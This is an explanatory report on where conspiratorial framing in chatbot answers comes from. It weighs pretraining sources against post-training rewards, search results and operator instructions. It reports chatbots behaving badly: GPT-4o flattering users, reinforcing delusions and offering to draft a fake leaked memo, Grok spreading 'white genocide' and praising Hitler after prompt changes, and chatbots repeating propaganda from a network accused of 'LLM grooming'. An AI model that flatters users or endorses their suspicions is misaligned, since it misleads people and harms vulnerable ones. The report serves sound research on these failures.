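# Tracing Conspiratorial Framings in Chatbot Outputs to Pretraining Data

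## Two explanations for conspiratorial language in chatbots

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok run on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Companies train these models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, where there is a great deal of writing about secret plots. Chatbots sometimes use similar language. They hint that the official account of an event leaves something out, treat a coincidence as a clue, or tell a user that powerful people are hiding what the user has found.

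Conspiratorial language in chatbots has two main explanations. The first is that particular sources in the training text taught the model to write this way. The second is that later training, which companies use to make a model pleasant and useful, favours such language, and that the model could have assembled it from almost any storytelling. Developers should clean the data if the first explanation is right, but doing so would achieve little if the second is. Few experiments test conspiratorial language directly, so much of the evidence comes from related behaviour such as flattery, toxic language or verbal tics.

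### Assertion, framing and endorsement

A conspiracy theory is a claim that a secret group caused an event or is hiding the truth about it. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026), an audit of seven chatbots, uses a similar definition from earlier scholarship, in which a conspiracy theory explains an event by "the machinations of powerful people, who attempt to conceal their role".

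A chatbot asserts a conspiracy theory when it states the theory as true. For example, it might answer a question about a closed reservoir with "The water company poisoned the reservoir and paid the inspectors to keep quiet." (This example and the next two are invented.)

Conspiratorial framing is wording that presents a matter as hidden, coordinated and suppressed, whether or not the speaker proposes a specific theory. An example is "Ask yourself why the test results came out on a Friday night, and who would rather you didn't read them," which accuses nobody and contains almost nothing a fact-checker could check.

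A chatbot can also endorse a user's suspicion without adding a claim of its own. For example, a user might write that the neighbours and the water company are working together to drive them out, and the chatbot might reply, "You're not imagining it. You've noticed something most people miss."

None of this settles whether the suspicion is true, since a chatbot can describe a real cover-up in neutral language or make an accident such as a burst pipe sound like a cover-up. In *CONSPIRED*, Bates, Glockner and colleagues (2025) labelled excerpts from conspiracy articles for traits such as extreme distrust of official accounts and reading random events as deliberate. They treat these as traits of reasoning, separate from accuracy, and point out that some conspiracy theories, such as those about Watergate and the US National Security Agency's surveillance programmes, later proved correct.

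Training may also affect the three behaviours unevenly. *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (2025) tested several models on survey statements and found moderate agreement with general ones, such as the claims that nothing happens by coincidence and that the public never hears the truth. The paper speculates that developers train against specific, explicit beliefs and that the general mindset is harder to target. Endorsement is even harder to identify. FitzGerald and colleagues recorded empathy as a separate category because a chatbot may express sympathy before correcting the user, who may hear only the sympathy.

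### How an answer comes about

Most companies keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI does not. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of building a family of models, so it is a convenient example.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or fragment of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model to give the actual next token a higher probability. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed, the first with 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on code, mathematics and general knowledge, and the second with 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If given the opening of a forum post about a cover-up, it will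 probably continue the post in a similar way.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in three steps. Fine-tuning keeps the prediction task but trains the model on example conversations. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same question and shifts the model toward the one marked as better, so the model learns the preferences of whoever did the marking. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about 9. The two stages overlap somewhat, since the Olmo team deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare for post-training.

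More text reaches the model after training ends. The operator, the company that runs the chatbot, writes instructions that precede every conversation. A chatbot with web search also receives passages from the pages it finds, which may never have been in its training data. Each reply also builds on everything both sides have written in the conversation, including the chatbot's own earlier hints.

Any of these can produce conspiratorial output with no change to the model. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans in which researchers told several leading models to argue for a conspiracy theory. The models did so persuasively, except for GPT-5.2, which almost entirely refused, so training still limits what an instruction can bring out. FitzGerald and colleagues found a milder case in Grok-2 Mini. Its optional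 "Fun Mode", presumably the same model under different instructions, was more likely than the standard version to present conspiracy theories as one side of an open debate.

### Sources that taught the language

FitzGerald and colleagues illustrate the first explanation with the assassination of John F. Kennedy. For sixty years, people have argued over the same scraps of evidence in books, documentaries and forums. A model trained on web text will learn to associate "grassy knoll" and "second shooter" with talk of a plot as well as with the official investigation. They argue that post-training can discourage the model from concluding that there was a plot, but can't fully remove the associations.

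Their audit fits this up to a point. On Kennedy, the chatbots were unusually non-committal and often presented rival theories and the official findings as equally credible. But the Kennedy theory was one of five older ones that the researchers chose because people had discussed them all online for at least fifteen years. On two of the others, chemtrails and the claim that 9/11 was an inside job, the chatbots mostly countered with facts. An abundance of conspiratorial text therefore can't by itself explain why the chatbots treated Kennedy differently, and FitzGerald and colleagues suggest other reasons, including laxer safeguards and the questions about the case that remain open. They did the audit in late 2024 without access to any chatbot's training data.

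The pretraining explanation also has to be more specific than "pretraining matters", because everything a model writes depends on pretraining in some way, even its spelling. The hypothesis worth testing is that an identifiable set of documents, such as certain forums or a few dozen websites, contributes far more to conspiratorial language than other text of the same size. If so, a model trained without those documents would write noticeably less like a conspiracy theorist.

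### A habit that training rewards

The second explanation is that conspiratorial plots are common in other kinds of writing. In a thriller, an investigator whom nobody believes follows a trail of clues to a hidden cause. Much reporting on Watergate and many histories of intelligence agencies have the same plot, and debunking articles retell conspiracy theories before refuting them. A model trained on these texts could write conspiratorially even if its data contained no conspiracy websites.

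Something would still have to make a chatbot use this skill, and post-training could do that. If the people or programs that score answers prefer ones that agree with the user or hold the user's attention, then "You've noticed something most people miss" scores well. Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, address whether scorers prefer agreement.

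OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a similar case involving a harmless verbal tic. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly eighty times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. A broad internet trend would have spread the word fairly evenly across ChatGPT's answers. The reward for that personality favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. The habit then grew by almost the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instruction as in samples with it, and it later appeared in the example answers for fine-tuning GPT-5.5.

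OpenAI does not compare the model with one retrained without the reward, so the causal claim rests on a correlation, though a strong one. Even so, a search for web pages that mention goblins often would have missed the cause, because the model learned the word in pretraining, as it learned every word, but used it frequently because of the reward.

### Repertoire and selection

That points toward a mixed view, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop in *The Persona Selection Model*, published on the alignment blog of Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. They argue that a model has to learn to simulate a forum poster or a character in a novel to predict what that person will write next, so pretraining leaves it with a large repertoire of characters. Post-training then draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, conspiracy forums and thrillers would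 both add to the repertoire, and post-training would determine how much of either comes through in the Assistant's answers. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is, and they offer it as a general model of assistants without focusing on conspiratorial language.

The clearest evidence that the two stages depend on each other comes from models trained on mathematics. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on known mixtures of text, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two of their datasets, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, contained solutions in recognisably different formats. One model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, but reinforcement learning shifted it to the TinyGSM format within one pass over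 the training questions. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The new base model started with much the same mix of formats and was given the same reward, but it ended up writing almost exclusively in the OpenMathInstruct1 format, with lower accuracy. The pretraining data therefore changed which format the reward favoured, and this was hard to predict from the base model's output.

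"Selection" may be too narrow a word for what post-training does. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that reinforcement learning combined steps a model already knew into compressed procedures. On a logic task, the trained model reached solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely reached in 1,024 attempts before training. Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether reinforcement learning amplifies old abilities or builds new ones depends on the base model. Training makes complete solutions more common if the base model already produces them occasionally. If the model has only the component skills, training has to combine them, which can fail if the model never produces a complete solution to reward.

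Applying this to a writing style rather than formal reasoning is speculative but useful. If a base model sometimes produces whole conspiratorial answers, post-training only has to make them more common. If it has only the parts, perhaps a suspicious tone, some flattery and a sense of suspense, post-training would have to combine them, and no single pretraining document would contain the result.

### Three meanings of "traced to"

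People who say that an answer "traces to" a document can mean quite different things:

- The same words occur in the data. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, define an exact-match test that gives a document 1 if it contains the passage word for word and 0 otherwise.
- Similar content is associated with the behaviour. The data contains text on the same theme or in the same style, and the behaviour tends to go with it. One test of similarity is textual entailment, which asks whether the document supports what the answer says.
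- Removing the data would change the behaviour. This is the counterfactual effect: the difference between the model as it is and the model that the same training would have produced without those documents.

Worledge and colleagues call a source "corroborative" if it supports an output and a training item "contributive" if it influenced the model. A source can be one without the other. The phrase "they don't want you to know" appears on so many pages that deleting any one of them would change nothing. A fact-checking article may quote the exact sentence it refutes. Conversely, methods that estimate influence sometimes identify training documents with no visible connection to the subject.

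Even the counterfactual meaning needs filling in. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define the influence of a training item as the expected value of

B(altered model) − B(original model),

where B is some measure of behaviour. The answer depends on the choice of B, on the change to the data, and on the retraining process that produces the altered model. In experiments on a small image classifier, where they could compute the answers exactly, removing training examples and giving them extra weight ranked those examples differently. So two methods can disagree with neither of them being wrong. For a chatbot, B might be the probability of one sentence, or the share of a thousand answers that a judge marks as conspiratorial. The change might be deleting a website or doubling it.

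### Why the shares don't add up

Suppose a developer could train the same model four times, with and without a suspect body of source text, and with and without a reward for agreeable answers. The table gives invented figures for how often each version gives a conspiratorial answer to a fixed set of questions.

| | With the reward | Without the reward |
|---|---|---|
| With the source text | 12% | 2% |
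| Without the source text | 7% | 1% |

With the reward, removing the text lowers the rate from 12% to 7%, a difference of 5 percentage points. Without the reward, removing the text lowers the rate by only 1 point, from 2% to 1%. Removing the reward lowers the rate by 10 points when the text is present (from 12% to 2%) and by 6 points when it is absent (from 7% to 1%).

Together the two causes raise the rate by 11 points, from 1% to 12%. If the text is added first, it accounts for 1 point and the reward for 10. If the reward is added first, it accounts for 6 points and the text for 5. Averaging over both orders gives the text 3 points and the reward 8. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It's a reasonable way to divide a total, but it doesn't describe anything a developer could observe, because no single change in the table moves the rate by 3 points or by 8. The average includes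 an equal split of the 4 points (12 − 7 − 2 + 1) that appear only when both causes are present.

So the source text's share of the rise is 9%, 27% or 45%, depending on the question. This differs from the share "due to pretraining", because the 7% rate in the model without the source text also depends on everything else the model learned in pretraining about telling a story. Without any pretraining, the model couldn't write a sentence, so by that measure pretraining's share would be 100%.

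The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general point about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a 1974 essay reprinted as Lewontin (2006). If two men lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks doesn't measure how much of the wall each man built. Pearce (2022), writing with Sander Greenland, gives a numerical example involving smoking and asbestos. Of 35 lung cancers in a hypothetical group with both exposures, removing smoking would prevent 30, or 86%, and removing asbestos would prevent 25, or 71% (misprinted as 61% in the article). These percentages add up to well over 100% because 21 of the cases require both exposures and are counted twice.

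A training document's influence also depends on the other documents in the data. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that many attribution methods score each item separately and add up the scores, which ignores interactions and over-counts near-duplicates. If a hundred sites carry the same article about a poisoned reservoir, each copy may get a high score even though the hundredth added almost nothing.

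A developer can still ask what a particular change would do to a particular model. With the invented figures, filtering out the source text produces a drop of 5 points if the developer keeps the reward and 1 point if the developer has already removed it.

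## What conspiratorial output looks like and how often it appears

Researchers have to decide which answers count as conspiratorial before they can test whether removing a website or a reward from a chatbot's training would make it less conspiratorial. Conspiracy theories that a chatbot states as true are fairly easy to count, but conspiratorial framing is much harder to count.

### Six traits of conspiratorial writing

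Bates and colleagues adapted their labels from *The Conspiracy Theory Handbook*, a 2020 guide by Stephan Lewandowsky and John Cook for educators and fact-checkers. The handbook lists seven traits, but Bates and colleagues merged two kinds of distrust that were hard to tell apart in real text, leaving six. The examples here are invented.

| Trait | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | Accepts ideas that can't both be true | "The water was never contaminated, and they contaminated it on purpose." |
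| Overriding suspicion | Distrusts any official account | "If the inspectors call it safe, I'd stop drinking it." |
| Nefarious intent | Assumes that the motives are malicious | "They wanted the town to suffer." |
| Persecuted victim | Casts the speaker as both victim and hero | "They came after me because I kept asking." |
| Immune to evidence | Treats counter-evidence as part of the plot | "Of course the tests were clean. Who paid for them?" |
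| Re-interpreting randomness | Reads accidents as deliberate | "The pump failed the day the mayor left. You call that chance?" |

Two annotators spent 18 weeks marking passages in 59 articles. An existing collection of conspiracy texts supplied 41 of the articles, which dealt with events before 2020. The other 18 dealt with later events and came from GlobalResearch, a website known for spreading conspiracy theories. The annotators explained each label in writing, and one of the researchers settled their disagreements. The final dataset had 1,974 labelled excerpts. Overriding suspicion and nefarious intent were the most common traits and often appeared together. Contradiction made up only 1.6% of the labels, and the annotators hardly agreed on it.

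A second researcher then labelled 31 excerpts without seeing the earlier decisions. The agreement score was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A measure this rough would still show a large difference between two models, but a small difference might only reflect the labelling. The scheme also describes the attitude of a text's author and has no trait for a chatbot that congratulates a user on seeing through a cover-up.

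Language models apply the labels less well than people do. Bates and colleagues used F1, a score out of 100 that penalises missed traits and false alarms. Measured against the final labels, the annotators scored 62 at naming every trait in an excerpt and 70 at naming the main one. The best model they tested, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 43 and 61. This is a problem for tracing the behaviour because researchers usually have a model judge the answers, as nobody can read hundreds of thousands of them.

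### Rewriting conspiratorial text

A model that can recognise these traits may still reproduce them. Bates and colleagues took 50 of their conspiratorial excerpts and 50 claims on similar topics that fact-checkers had refuted, and asked six models to make each one sound more journalistic. The models complied without resistance for 40.3% of the excerpts, compared with 19.7% of the refuted claims. In the remaining cases, they refused or engaged with the text while acknowledging that something was wrong with it.

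Bates and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the comparison. The excerpts ran to 80–120 words while the claims were single sentences, so the models may have been reacting to length. Well-known false claims are also more likely to have appeared in the training data. They argue that length alone can't explain why the gap varied so much between models. DeepSeek-R1 refused 2% of the excerpts and 48% of the claims, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 44% and 48%. That's a fair point, but some models may be more sensitive to length than others.

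GPT-4o refused only 6% of the excerpts, although it recognised the traits about as well as Claude did. The ability to recognise conspiratorial writing therefore seems to be separate from the tendency to refuse to produce it. This fits the idea that post-training controls refusal, but the two models come from different companies and also differ in their pretraining data.

Bates and colleagues also ran their whole dataset through GPT-4o, which refused 10.3% of the time. Refusals were significantly more likely only when the text alleged nefarious intent or showed immunity to evidence, and not when it showed extreme suspicion or read patterns into accidents, which make up much of conspiratorial framing. Because the user supplied the text and asked for a polished version, the experiment is weak evidence about what chatbots write unprompted.

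### Questions from a curious user

FitzGerald and colleagues came closer to ordinary use. They wrote questions for a "casually curious" person who has heard a rumour or a politician's remark and asks a chatbot about it. Three of their five older theories concerned Kennedy, chemtrails and 9/11. The other two were that Barack Obama was born in Kenya and that a "Great Replacement" of white populations is under way. They added four from the news of late 2024:

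- Democrats had created and controlled Hurricane Milton.
- Haitian immigrants were eating household pets.
- Donald Trump's attempted assassination that July was staged.
- Trump or his advisers had rigged the 2024 election.

Each theory got between 5 and 15 questions. Some were neutral ("Who killed JFK?") and some were leading ("Why did the CIA kill JFK?").

The researchers coded each answer for ten features. Six recorded whether the answer described the theory, avoided the question, countered the theory with facts, pointed to reliable sources, expressed empathy, or expressed disapproval. The other four were warning signs: presenting the theory and the official findings as equals (false balance), staying non-committal, playing down the theory's seriousness, and encouraging the user to investigate it further. In an earlier version of the paper, FitzGerald and colleagues report that agreement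 between coders ranged from 0.65 for disapproval to 0.95 for false balance.

These codes catch some framing that a fact-checker would miss. For example, ChatGPT 4 Mini wrote that many people believe further investigation into Kennedy's death may "uncover more truths". This accurately describes public opinion, but it suggests that someone is hiding something.

The chatbots countered the conspiracy theory in 78% of answers to suspicious, leading questions and 73% of answers to neutral ones, so leading questions didn't make them more compliant. They expressed empathy slightly more often when the question was leading (10% of answers, compared with 7% for neutral questions). The audit didn't include extended conversations, in which a persistent user might have made the chatbots more compliant.

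The chatbots differed much more from one another. Perplexity was the most consistent at countering theories and citing reliable sources. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, especially political ones. Grok's "Fun Mode" joked that the truth about the supposedly rigged election "remains elusive". When asked about 9/11, it directed users to websites that promote the inside-job theory.

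Answers also varied by theory. The Great Replacement and the claim about Haitian immigrants drew the most disapproval, while the chatbots countered the theories about Trump less consistently. When a question blamed Israel for 9/11, even Fun Mode stopped presenting both sides. From these answers, FitzGerald and colleagues infer that companies build their guardrails selectively, focusing mostly on racism, national traumas and long-running political disputes. They couldn't inspect the guardrails themselves.

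All of these models are old, so results from ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo and Grok-2 Mini provide little evidence of how often a current chatbot would give such answers. The differences between conspiracy theories are more informative than the rates themselves.

### General suspicion and specific theories

*Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* tests general conspiratorial attitudes, because a model's answer about a specific theory, such as chemtrails, may depend on safeguards specific to that theory. The researchers took 126 statements from questionnaires that psychologists use to measure conspiratorial thinking and asked four open models to rate their agreement from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. The models were Gemma 3, Qwen3, Mistral Small and a version of Gemma 3 with its refusals removed.

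Agreement averaged 3.8 on statements that the truth is hidden from the public, 3.4 on statements that there are no coincidences, and only 2.2 on statements about UFOs and aliens. Agreement was weakest in Qwen3, and stronger in the altered Gemma than in the standard models.

The 3.8 is less alarming than it looks, because a sensible person could accept one of the statements, that many very important things happen without the public ever hearing about them. The models averaged 3.9 on it, and people in an earlier survey averaged 4.1. Responses to the statement that seemingly unconnected events are often the result of secret activities are better evidence of a conspiratorial leaning. The models averaged 3.8 on it and people 2.9, though this is only one statement and the models' average is uncertain by about half a point either way.

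Prompting had a much larger effect. When the researchers put a list of conspiratorial beliefs into the models' instructions, average agreement rose above 4.5 on the conspiratorial themes, while answers to unrelated control questions barely changed. Asking the models to answer as a person of a given age, income and political affiliation moved the scores toward neutral, so models that had rejected a conspiratorial statement now rejected it less firmly.

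The researchers suggest that safety training targets specific conspiracy beliefs more than the general mindset, but they acknowledge that this is speculation. They didn't examine the models' training data or compare any model before and after safety training. It's also easier to agree that politicians hide their motives than that aliens have visited Earth, so a model that had only learned to imitate people might make the same distinction without safety training.

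The altered Gemma is the closest thing to a test of the researchers' suggestion. Its stronger agreement suggests that safety training reduces agreement, although removing refusals from a finished model isn't the same as never training it to refuse. To support the suggestion, the alteration would also have to raise agreement with specific theories more than it raises general suspicion.

### Long conversations

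Surveys and single questions don't show what happens when a chatbot and a user build on each other's ideas for hours. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. They tested each model through both the ChatGPT website and the API, the programming interface that most researchers use and that lets software send requests to a model.

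Another model, Kimi K2, played the user. It was instructed to be trusting and to let the chatbot lead it into delusional thinking, but not to initiate such thinking itself. Of the 14 opening messages, five concerned conspiracy topics, such as the number of redactions in vaccine contracts. Another five resembled the beginnings of mania or psychosis, and the rest covered subjects such as AI consciousness. Two research assistants graded every reply, scoring each instance of a behaviour from 1 to 3 for strength. The table shows the average total score per turn.

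| | Delusion reinforcement | Escalation | Sycophancy | Pushback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 6.59 | 3.01 | 1.98 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 3.57 | 1.73 | 1.66 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, API | 1.02 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 1.06 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4o, but it still flattered the user more than it pushed back. Smaller differences are less reliable because the graders often disagreed. The correlation between their scores was 0.41 across all behaviours and only 0.21 for sycophancy.

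Of these categories, the conspiracy conversations bear most directly on the question. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o's harmful behaviours outweighed its helpful ones in all five conspiracy conversations, but the helpful behaviours outweighed the harmful ones in three of the five conversations resembling mania or psychosis. Perhaps GPT-4o had learned to recognise a mental health crisis better than a conspiracy theory, though five conversations of each kind is a very small sample.

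One of the conspiracy conversations began with vaccines and moved to mislabelled vials. GPT-4o told the simulated user, "You're not imagining a conspiracy—you're mapping a structural blind spot". It offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo, remarked that the result read like a real leak, and suggested adding a fake internal denial. The flattery and suspicion are typical of conspiratorial framing, but the memo and denial could have come from thrillers.

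In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from real conversations involving 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly caused psychological harm. Some participants responded to a survey advertised publicly and by word of mouth, some came through a support organisation called the Human Line Project, and journalists referred others. The researchers excluded logs with no sign of delusion. Among messages for which the logs identified the model, 81% involved GPT-4o.

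The chatbots ascribed historical, cosmic or spiritual importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. This figure measures an extreme form of flattery rather than conspiratorial framing, which none of the study's 28 categories covers directly. It is still relevant because a user has to believe that a discovery matters before believing that anyone would want to suppress it. In one log, the chatbot dismissed articles that contradicted the user's beliefs about AI sentience and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having found "something they have worked very hard to suppress".

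The 37.5% may well be too high. Gemini 3 Flash labelled the messages, and Moore and colleagues checked a sample by hand. Among 280 randomly chosen messages, ten for each category, the model found 49 matches, but a majority of the human reviewers accepted only 19 of them. Accuracy varied by category, so this check doesn't establish the error rate for grand significance.

Conversations also tended to continue for longer after messages of this kind. Grand praise may keep people talking, and simulations suggest sycophancy could lead a user into delusional beliefs. But excited users might also write more and attract more praise, and a correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

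Neither study estimates how often an ordinary user encounters conspiratorial language, because Kirgis and colleagues designed their simulated user to be easily led, and Moore and colleagues looked for people who had come to harm. The newest chatbot any of these studies measured is GPT-5, released in August 2025. Later models may behave quite differently, as GPT-5.2's refusals to argue for conspiracy theories suggest.

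### What the differences suggest about causes

When one chatbot's answers differ between conspiracy theories, a difference between models can't be the cause. Fun Mode's answers, for example, entertained the theory that 9/11 was an inside job but not the version that blamed Israel. This suggests a safeguard against antisemitism, but pretraining could produce the same pattern if most web pages that mention the antisemitic version condemn it.

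The chatbots' answers about Hurricane Milton are harder to trace to specific documents. The conspiracy theory was only weeks old during the audit, almost certainly too recent for the pretraining data, yet the chatbots countered it about as consistently as those about 9/11. They may have drawn on a general habit of debunking or on older text about weather control. Some could also search the web, which can bring either fact-checks or propaganda into an answer.

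Differences between GPT-4o and GPT-5 are hard to trace to one cause, since OpenAI may have changed the pretraining data, the post-training and the instructions all at once. Comparing results for the same model name at two dates is more useful. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the API in October 2025 and compared the results with an August benchmark that had used the same 14 opening messages. Harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones by roughly ten to one in August, but by October the ratio had reversed. A company is unlikely to repeat pretraining in two months and keep the same name, so the probable cause is further post-training, new instructions or a filter.

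Even that wouldn't show where the language came from, because later training could suppress phrases the model learned from a single forum. None of these studies varied the pretraining text.

GPT-4o reinforced delusions nearly twice as strongly through the API as on the ChatGPT website, although OpenAI describes the API versions as the models behind ChatGPT. If the underlying model was the same, the difference came from something outside it, such as the operator's instructions, a moderation filter or a system that redirects sensitive conversations to another model.

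## Prompts, search results and operator instructions as causes

GPT-4o behaved differently on the ChatGPT website than through the API, which is a reason for caution in tracing an answer to training data. The answer may instead come from pages found in a live search, the operator's instructions, or the user's own messages. Screenshots of strange answers rarely include the search results or the instructions, and they often leave out most of the conversation.

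### Pages from a live search

A chatbot with web search can repeat a claim that first appeared yesterday. xAI, the company that makes Grok, described a case in July 2025, quoted in a blog post by the software developer Willison (2025). Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI responded by changing Grok's instructions.

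The best-known claim that someone is deliberately using this route comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes the Pravda network, some 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, although one of its English-language sites had fewer than a thousand visitors a month. A US nonprofit, the American Sunlight Project, had suggested that the articles were intended mainly for AI systems and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

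NewsGuard took 15 false claims from the Pravda network and presented each to ten chatbots in three ways: as an innocent question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from a "malign actor" who wanted misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles that contained false claims.

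NewsGuard's report treats search results and training data as almost the same thing, but its evidence is mostly about search. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before the report was published, and no company could have put that article through pretraining in time. The figures also imply that at least 95 of the 151 or so answers that repeated a claim did not link to Pravda. Those answers could have come from other websites, from pretraining, or from a chatbot accepting the question's premise.

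Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, proposed data voids as a different explanation. A data void is a topic with few reliable pages, so a search returns whatever there is. They reasoned that the network's sites would turn up in answers to many kinds of question if it had groomed the chatbots, but mainly in answers to obscure questions if data voids were responsible.

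In April 2025, researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern. They used four separate copies of each chatbot in each city, which produced 416 answers. Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned broad claims that the press had widely debunked, and five matched details that appeared only in Pravda stories. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to Pravda sites, and just four of those used the link to support the claim. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of the 34, the prompts matching Pravda-only details produced the other 20, and the prompts about broad claims produced none.

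This is consistent with the data-void explanation, but it doesn't rule out manipulation of search results. Both would produce links on obscure topics, because a network that floods the web will have most success where it has least competition. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately and don't aim at gaps in coverage. That is a good argument against a targeted campaign, but an untargeted one could still succeed wherever there was a gap.

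The false answers and the Pravda links also came mostly from different chatbots. Based on the reported percentages, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, while Copilot gave nearly all the links. Unless Gemini was retrieving Pravda pages without citing them, something other than those pages caused most of the false answers.

### The dispute over prompts

Much of the gap between 34% and 5% may come from the questions asked. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, didn't publish the full set or its coding scheme, and counted claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. The last objection is only partly fair, because NewsGuard had a separate category for debunking. However, it did count a repeated claim as misinformation when the chatbot added only a caveat urging caution.

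In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard calls the leading and malign prompts "a feature, not a bug", because some real users have an agenda. Such prompts are reasonable in a study of misuse but a problem for tracing causes, since a malign prompt mostly measures whether the chatbot will follow instructions. NewsGuard also points out that a later replication will get different results because chatbots start to cite new fact-checks. If so, the answers depended heavily on what a search could find that month, which is close to what the data void explanation predicts.

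Neither study could test whether Pravda articles had any effect through pretraining. That requires planting documents in the data and training a model on them.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the share of false answers in NewsGuard's audits rose from 18% to 35% in a year. Over the same period, chatbots gained web search and stopped declining to answer questions about the news. A chatbot that answers every question will make more mistakes than one that often declines, even if nothing on the web has changed.

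### Chatbots compared with search engines

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with NewsGuard, added ordinary search engines as a comparison. The researchers chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, all first seen since December 2025. They wrote a neutral and a leading question about each story and tested them in July 2026 on four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

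The chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. The search engines left it completely unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, but less often than the AI summaries above search results. The comparison is rough, because a search engine was counted as failing only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

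Even so, the chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines listed them, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from how they used the pages they found. ChatGPT, for instance, warned that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media.

Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sites may have misled it, or a shortage of reliable coverage may have caused both the citations and the failures. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper that found more inaccurate answers when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce.

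These audits all measured false claims, not conspiratorial framing. Some of the Pravda stories are conspiracy theories, such as the one about secret American bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine, but others are ordinary false news, such as the claim that Volodymyr Zelensky banned Donald Trump's social network.

### Hidden instructions: the Grok incidents

In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about an organised campaign to exterminate white people there. It did so for several hours, even when someone asked about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI said that an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt on X had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. SpaceDaily reported that Grok had given a user much the same explanation, which would be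 poor evidence on its own because it came from the chatbot itself.

xAI didn't attribute everything Grok said that month to the change. The Decoder (2025) notes that the company left open whether it also explained a reply questioning the Holocaust death toll.

The July incident is more informative because xAI (2025) published the instructions involved. On the night of 7 July, a code update added an old set of instructions to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. Over the next 16 hours, the bot posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler before xAI switched it off. One added line told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Anyone looking for the source of conspiratorial language would suspect that line first.

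xAI then ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to find out which ones matter, and blamed three other lines. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Together, the company concluded, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce hateful views already present in a thread. Since xAI was investigating extremist replies, the result doesn't clear the line about scepticism of causing conspiratorial framing.

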